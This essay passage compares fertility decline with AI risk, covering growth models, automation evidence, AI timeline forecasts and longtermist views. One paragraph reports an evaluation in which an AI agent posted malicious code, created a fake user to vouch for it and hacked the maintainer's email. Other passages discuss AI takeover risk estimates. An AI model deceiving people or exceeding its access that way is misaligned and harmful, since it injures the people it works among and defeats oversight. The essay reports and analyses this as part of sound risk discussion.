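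Hanson and people who worry about AI disagree most sharply here, because AIs that evolve under competition, free of human values, are close to what those people most want to prevent. If they are right about the danger, Hanson's remedy for cultural drift could kill or disempower everyone it was meant to help.

A reader made a similar objection under the post, asking why anyone would want more adaptive AI when the obvious adaptation would be to cut humans out. The reader also pointed out that Hanson uses "adaptive" to mean several things: a culture that spreads, a culture whose members have many surviving children, and an AI that makes money for its owner. These can conflict, since a company that demands long hours may prosper while its employees have fewer children.

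Another objection, from Ivan, is that Hanson wants to save parts of a culture that selection is removing, yet blames its troubles on people who ignore selection. Hanson answers that people should choose the few things they value most and combine them with habits that help a group survive. This is reasonable advice, but it treats survival as a means, something a culture needs to do any good. Hanson's own regret about open inquiry suggests that survival alone doesn't make a culture good.

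### Replacing researchers

Whether AI can escape Jones's ceiling depends on whether it can do research. At the 2020 webinar, Northwestern University economist Ben Jones described two ways automation could make growth explode. If machines produced all goods, including more machines, growth would keep accelerating as technology improved. If machines also produced all new ideas, and each idea made the next one easier, output would in theory become infinite by a definite date.

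He gave several reasons for doubt. Some tasks may resist automation, and growth would then depend on them. Computers improved enormously for decades without speeding up economic growth, because people still needed things that computers couldn't improve, such as quicker travel. Ideas may also be running out. A β of 3 means that each discovery makes the next one harder, and Trammell noted that on such estimates even self-improving robot researchers could not produce infinite growth. They could still make growth faster than it is now.

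But avoiding the Empty Planet requires much less than an explosion. In Jones's equation with β at 3, research effort has to grow by 3% a year to keep knowledge growing by 1%. If AI could do everything human researchers do, companies would only have to expand their computing at that rate. If human and machine effort contributed equally and each could partly make up for the other, machine effort would have to grow by 7% a year to keep total effort growing by 3% while the number of people fell by 1%. The shrinking population would still set the limit only if some essential step always needed a human and machines could not make up for it at all.

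Rachael Ngai of the London School of Economics thought in 2020 that AI would take a long time to replace human researchers, because it rarely recognized when someone in a video was drinking coffee. That evidence is long out of date, and AI has decades to improve before the world's population is likely to peak. Hanson expects innovation to stall in 50 to 100 years and has doubted that cheap human-level AI will arrive before then, but Ivan is right to call this pessimistic. Charles Jones himself said at the webinar that AI might remove the need for people in producing ideas.

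### Replacing workers

The evidence that machines can replace missing workers is better, because ageing countries have used them this way for years. Equitable Growth's *Demographics, robots, and global economic growth* reports that Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found no sign that ageing had slowed economic growth, and that early results linked ageing to greater use of robots. Their explanation is that a shortage of workers raises wages, which gives firms a reason to buy machines.

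*Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2026) extended this to 70 years of data from many countries and US local labour markets. Where there had been one fewer birth a year per 100 people, output per working-age adult was about 22% higher after 40 years and 29% higher after 60, according to the Stone Center's *Why falling birth rates haven’t slowed economic growth* (2026). The gain made up for the smaller number of workers, so total output was no lower. Places with fewer births also produced more patents for labour-saving technology. Better schooling and more women in paid work did not explain the pattern.

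To separate the effects of an ageing population from those of a shrinking one, the researchers compared military and civilian deaths in the Second World War. Countries with more military deaths, which were mostly of young men, later had higher income per person, while countries with more civilian deaths, which occurred at all ages, later had lower income. This supports the idea that a shortage of young workers encourages automation, though countries that lost many civilians often suffered other destruction too.

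These results are strong evidence against the claim that low birth rates must ruin an economy within a few decades. But they don't test Jones's model. A country with few births could still use ideas from the rest of the world, whose population more than tripled over the period, and a comparison between countries can't detect a slowdown that affects all of them. The civilian deaths slightly support Jones's model, because in that case a smaller population went with lower income.

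The coming declines are also much larger. The Stone Center expects China's working-age population to fall from a peak of 1 billion to about 300 million by 2100. Automation may not help every ageing country equally. *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye, 2026) models a future in which automation spreads ten times faster than it has recently. In that future, AI does the work of missing people but does not restore China's position, because investment flows to the country with the best technology, which the paper assumes is still the United States. In 2100 the United States produces 25.3% of world output and China produces 16.9%.

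### Replacing consumers and taxpayers

Fewer births mean fewer customers as well as fewer workers. Immigration usually has little effect on wages because newcomers spend money as well as work, and fewer births may have little effect for the same reason. If so, labour will not become as scarce as Acemoglu expects, and firms will have less reason to automate. Since 1950, firms in ageing countries have been able to sell to a growing world population, but they will lose that option if population shrinks everywhere.

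Having fewer customers also reduces the reward for new ideas, since developing a drug costs the same whether a thousand people need it or a million. Acemoglu and Joshua Linn found in earlier work that drug companies innovate more when their market grows. AI could offset the effect of a smaller market by making research cheaper, and richer customers could each buy more. But using AI to do scientists' work would not replace the lost customers.

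Pensions and government budgets are an easier problem. AI could readily relieve the strain on them, which Geruso and Spears call the standard case for worrying about low birth rates. But more of a country's income may go to the owners of AI, and pension systems funded by wage taxes would then run short. Governments could tax profits instead, unless the owners had the political power to stop them.

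The change might also come late. Ben Jones pointed out that capital owners' share of income stayed fairly steady through the twentieth century despite much automation. Automated goods became cheap, so people spent more of their money on work that only humans could do, and the share of income going to wages held steady. Revenue from wage taxes could therefore hold up until machines can do nearly everything.

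## The case that AI risk comes first

People who rank AI first argue mainly from timing, as the Collinses' critic on LessWrong did. They think low birth rates will do most of their damage over a century or more, and they expect transformative AI, which could do most human work, including research, to arrive well before then. Once it does, they argue, either people will be dead or powerless, or output and discovery will no longer depend on population size.

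In *Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries*, an essay published on his site Astral Codex Ten no later than August 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that AI risk comes first. He calls the claim that underpopulation could cause human extinction "100% false". He accepts that it could make life unpleasant in some countries but doesn't think it belongs near the top of anyone's list of worries.

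His main reason is that "2100 is not a real year". He expects a technological singularity before then, a change so profound that speculating about what follows is pointless. He thinks AI would probably cause it, and if not, genetic engineering for higher intelligence would. He gives "maybe a 5-10% chance" that neither happens.

Alexander also argues that nobody can consistently fear both mass technological unemployment, which is a surplus of workers, and having too few young workers to support the old. He is right about a whole economy at any one time. But a country could lack workers in the 2030s and jobs in the 2050s, or lack nurses while its accountants are unemployed. Someone unsure how fast automation will come can also reasonably prepare for both, though not assume that both will happen.

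He thinks population makes little difference to innovation because ideas are getting harder to find so quickly. Research he reviewed suggested that the number of scientists must grow about tenfold each century to keep science moving at the same pace. Without that growth, science might slow to 10% of its present speed by 2100, and a population 30% smaller would reduce this to 7%. The small difference is reassuring if the population drops by 30% once, but in Charles Jones's model the harm comes from a decline that never stops. A population shrinking by 1% a year loses 30% in its first 36 years and keeps shrinking.

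Some of Alexander's population figures are now out of date. He expected the world's population to grow for another 80 years, level off shortly after 2100, and take centuries to fall below its present size. The UN now expects the peak in the mid-2080s, and Fernández-Villaverde expects it in the 2050s. In IIASA's central scenario, the population would fall below today's level in about 2150 if the decline were steady. Alexander also expected China to have 800 million people in 2100, but the Stone Center's forecast of about 300 million people of working age suggests a total nearer 600 million. The newer projections bring the problem forward by decades, but most of the damage would still come after 2100.

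In *Fertility and the AI event horizon*, the economist Scott Sumner concludes more modestly that rapid progress in AI would make it impossible to forecast any social trend, including fertility. If robots did almost all the work, people might have so many new amusements that they had even fewer children, or raising children might become so cheap and enjoyable that large families gave people the sense of purpose that work once did. Sumner has distrusted population forecasts since the overpopulation scare of his youth turned out to be wrong.

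His argument weakens any projection that runs for 300 years, but it doesn't show that AI is the greater threat. If nobody can predict fertility after AI arrives, we can't assume that it will recover.

### How soon transformative AI might arrive

Some of the shortest timelines for the arrival of transformative AI come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. In the group's November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues said that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They mean AI that a company would rather have than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

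Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had in the past. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. They calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, under even their most aggressive model, the chance of this happening by November was below 4%.

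METR's estimate is uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. But several simpler extrapolations also gave dates between 2027 and mid-2028. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who is also very worried about AI, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little under 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he warned that some people were overreacting and treating superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) as the expected outcome for 2027.

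Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI on human feedback and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, began a lecture in Toronto in November 2026 by saying he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", as Wells (2026) reported in *Driverless*. By a takeover he meant that AI systems would make the decisions humans make now, and that even an American president would be unable to stop them. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

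A week later, Christiano said the risk of AI takeover over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. He saw a one-in-three chance that the current path would lead within a year to superintelligence that could overthrow a government. He also thought no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control such a system, according to the interview summary in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*.

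*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports a case from a safety evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. An agent based on Anthropic's Claude had posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub. When the project's maintainer got in its way, the agent created a fake user to vouch for the code and hacked the maintainer's email. This is good evidence that AI systems will sometimes deceive people to complete a task, but much weaker evidence that they could take over the world.

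Larger panels expect a slower timetable. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records at prediction, about AI that could outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. Assuming it arrives, the median expert's best guess for the date was 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

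These forecasts predate METR's report, and similar forecasts have tended to underestimate the speed of AI progress. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. An AI solution to one appeared in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that over the previous 18 months superforecasters had underestimated progress even more than AI experts had.

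The difference between 2027 and 2050 matters a great deal to anyone trying to make AI safe, but much less to the argument from timing. Even 2065 is two decades before the UN's projected population peak, and the severe effects of depopulation would come long after that.

### A comparison in numbers

A simple calculation shows what the ranking depends on. It is an illustration, not an estimate of either danger. Let *p* be the chance that AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity, *q* the chance that no transformative AI arrives this century, and *d* the chance that depopulation then causes a comparable loss. If transformative AI removes the danger from depopulation whenever it arrives, AI is the greater threat when

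*p* > *q* × *d*

Musk's earlier estimate gives a *p* of 10–20%, and Alexander's gives a *q* of 5–10%. Even if *d* were 1, meaning that depopulation was certain to be catastrophic without AI, depopulation would contribute at most a 10% risk. AI would be at least as great a threat, and with *p* at 20% and *q* at 5% it would be four times as great.

But Alexander's figure is the chance of missing both AI and genetic engineering, so his *q* for AI alone should be higher. The expert panel's 80% suggests a *q* of about 20%. Musk's figure for *p* is also a guess, and many people would choose a much lower one. The table shows how large *d* would have to be for depopulation to be the greater threat.

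| Chance of AI catastrophe (*p*) | Chance of no transformative AI this century (*q*) | Depopulation is the greater threat if *d* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | impossible |
| 10% | 10% | impossible (level at 100%) |
| 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 1% | 10% | 10% |
| 1% | 20% | 5% |
| 1% | 50% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 20% | 0.5% |

So only someone who thinks AI catastrophe is very unlikely, or depopulation is very likely to be disastrous, could rank fertility decline first. Robin Hanson's low estimate of extinction risk could support that ranking. Doubting that transformative AI will come soon is not enough. Someone who gave it a 50% chance this century and put *p* at 10% would still need a *d* above 20%.

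The value of *d* is probably small. At one child per woman, humanity would take nearly five centuries to fall to 10,000 people, and would do so only if no large group returned to replacement fertility in that time. Even 5% seems high. If *d* is 5% and *q* is 20%, depopulation is a 1% risk, so AI comes first for anyone who puts *p* above 1%.

Most of the population decline that demographers expect could also be reversed, unlike extinction. The world's population grew from about 2 billion in the 1920s to over 8 billion a century later. If it fell back to 2 billion, people could still have larger families, resume research and rebuild cities, but not if AI had killed or permanently disempowered them.

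In *If something can't go on forever, it will stop* (2025), the economist John Quiggin answers the forecast of endless population decline with Stein's Law, which he uses as his title. The law is true but doesn't rule out a bad ending, since extinction would also stop the decline. Quiggin's conclusion also depends on people responding in time, which is likely because they would have centuries to do so.

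Smaller losses also count, in proportion to their size. In one version of Jones's model, a century of 1% annual decline leaves income about 10% lower than it would have been. Even if this loss were certain without AI and a tenth as bad as extinction, which greatly overstates the harm, with *q* at 20% it would count only as much as a 2% chance of extinction.

### How longtermists treat population

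Longtermists care about how many people will ever live, which gives them a reason to share pronatalists' concern about falling birth rates. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, worried that population decline, together with the growing difficulty of finding ideas, could end technological progress for a long time. He put the chance of such stagnation this century at about 35%.

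MacAskill thought stagnation could be dangerous as well as disappointing. A world stuck with the technology of the 1920s would have kept burning fossil fuels without clean alternatives. A future world might be stuck with the means to engineer deadly viruses but no good defence against them. Its values might also be worse by the time progress resumed.

This is probably the best reason for a longtermist to worry about birth rates, because it connects them to permanent loss. But it applies only if AI can't do the research that missing people would have done. Encouraging births is also a slow way to prevent stagnation, and training more of the existing population as researchers would help sooner. Jones estimates that population growth supplied only about 0.3 percentage points of the roughly 2% annual growth in American income per person over 60 years.

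How much population size matters also depends on population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy about choices that affect who is born and how many. *Good Breeding, Population Ethics and all that* (Schliesser, 2023) quotes MacAskill, who called the field crucial because it "greatly affects how we should evaluate the end of civilisation". If adding happy lives makes the world better, both extinction and a permanently smaller population are immense losses. The case for putting AI first is even stronger if only people who will exist anyway matter, because AI could still kill more than 8 billion of them, while those never born because of low fertility would lose nothing.

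Someone who does value additional lives can make a better case for pronatalism. Suppose the value of the future is the chance that humanity survives multiplied by the number of people who will live if it does. Raising either factor by 1% then does equal good. Alexandrie and Eden (2025) argue in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* that preventing extinction is not uniquely cost-effective in standard population models. But a larger generation now does this much good only if it makes all later generations larger too. If the future population depends on land, resources or AI rather than today's births, the gain shrinks.

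#### *With a Whimper*

Spears and Geruso wrote *With a Whimper* to persuade longtermists that depopulation belongs among their priorities. According to Jeff Kaufman's summary in *Perpetually Declining Population?* (2023), if birth rates common today persisted, births would fall below 10 million a year within 300 to 600 years, leaving about 560 million people. In that case, most of the people who will ever live might already have been born. The published version, *Depopulation and Longtermism*, adds that "it might not require a huge disaster" to end humanity's prospects after such a decline.

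History gives some reason to doubt that a smaller population would be less likely to recover from a disaster. The world had roughly 560 million people in 1600 and fewer when the Black Death arrived, yet humanity recovered. A future society of that size might be more fragile if it relied on complicated industries that few people knew how to run. Even so, a disaster would have to kill nearly everyone to prevent recovery, and most disasters that could do so would also threaten a population of 8 billion.

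Spears and Geruso don't expect high-fertility groups to prevent the decline, partly because such groups once had six children per woman and now have about 2.5. Kaufman replies that natural selection might favor higher fertility within every group. Before reliable contraception, a strong desire for sex was enough to produce children, so a desire for children mattered less. Now it matters a great deal, and any genes that strengthen it should spread. He admits that he isn't an expert and that a biological desire for children might lead people to have one child but not three. His mechanism is plausible over the centuries the projection covers, and nobody has shown that it is too weak to prevent the decline.

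#### Pronatalism as a cause

Effective altruists debated the question in 2025 under a post by the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, *Debate: Depopulation Matters*. Chappell called below-replacement fertility "perhaps the simplest and most probable extinction risk around", because it was the only one already on course to cause extinction. Others replied that for this to happen, present trends would have to continue long after population decline had transformed the society that produced them. Chappell conceded that high-fertility groups were the weakest point in his argument. But he said that if the only groups to survive were illiberal and anti-scientific, humanity might still lose much of its potential. That would raise *d*, though only if the groups' descendants never changed.

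One participant in the debate wanted governments and mainstream donors to spend more on addressing depopulation but didn't want any money moved from AI risk, animal welfare or global poverty. This person argued that AI might put the long-term future at stake within years or decades, and that billions of people and trillions of animals were already suffering.

Cost is another obstacle. Mowshowitz estimates that it takes about $300,000 in subsidies to produce one additional American birth. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that donors can save a life in Nigeria for about $3,100. Even someone who values creating a life as highly as saving one would achieve nearly 100 times as much per dollar by donating to save lives. Cheaper policies, such as removing rules that discourage large families, might narrow the gap.

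### If AI comes late, or people stop it

AI timelines may be wrong, but they would have to be too early by most of a century to justify putting birth rates first. Forecasters moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026). The AI Futures Project has repeatedly revised its forecasts within months. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one forecaster's median date for AI that could replace all of a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Such changes are a good reason to distrust any particular year.

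A long pause in AI development would be a more serious problem for the argument from timing. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and Christiano wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. The Collinses conceded that demographic collapse would be irrelevant if AI alignment went unsolved. But if people avoided the danger by never building transformative AI, they would still have to deal with low birth rates.

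But the pause would have to be very long for population decline to matter much. Christiano thinks the necessary security improvements might take six to 12 months, and even a 30-year pause would probably end before the world's population had fallen much. During the pause, people could still use the AI they already had, and they could restart development if a shrinking population became a desperate problem. The greater danger may be that they would restart too early. Ageing countries already buy more robots, and governments short of workers and tax revenue would have a strong reason to end a pause before anyone knew how to control more advanced AI.

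Demographic decline could make other dangers worse in more direct ways. A smaller, older population would have fewer researchers to prevent pandemics and less money left after paying pensions. The decline might also become harder to reverse the longer it lasted. One participant in the 2025 debate argued that as fewer voters have children, politics and culture become less supportive of parents, which lowers birth rates further. On this view, governments shouldn't wait to find out whether AI will solve the problem of population decline.

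This is a good argument for supporting parents now, but it does little to change the ranking. Almost everyone who will work on AI safety over the next 20 years has already been born, so higher birth rates would come too late to help. They could help with dangers in the 22nd century, but even that isn't certain. A researcher who had worked with Spears and Geruso described a model in which a fixed amount of human progress leads to a technology that destroys humanity. Additional people then only bring the technology sooner, without changing the total number of lives lived. Under other assumptions the extra people help or do harm, and the researcher thought there was too little evidence to say which assumptions were right.
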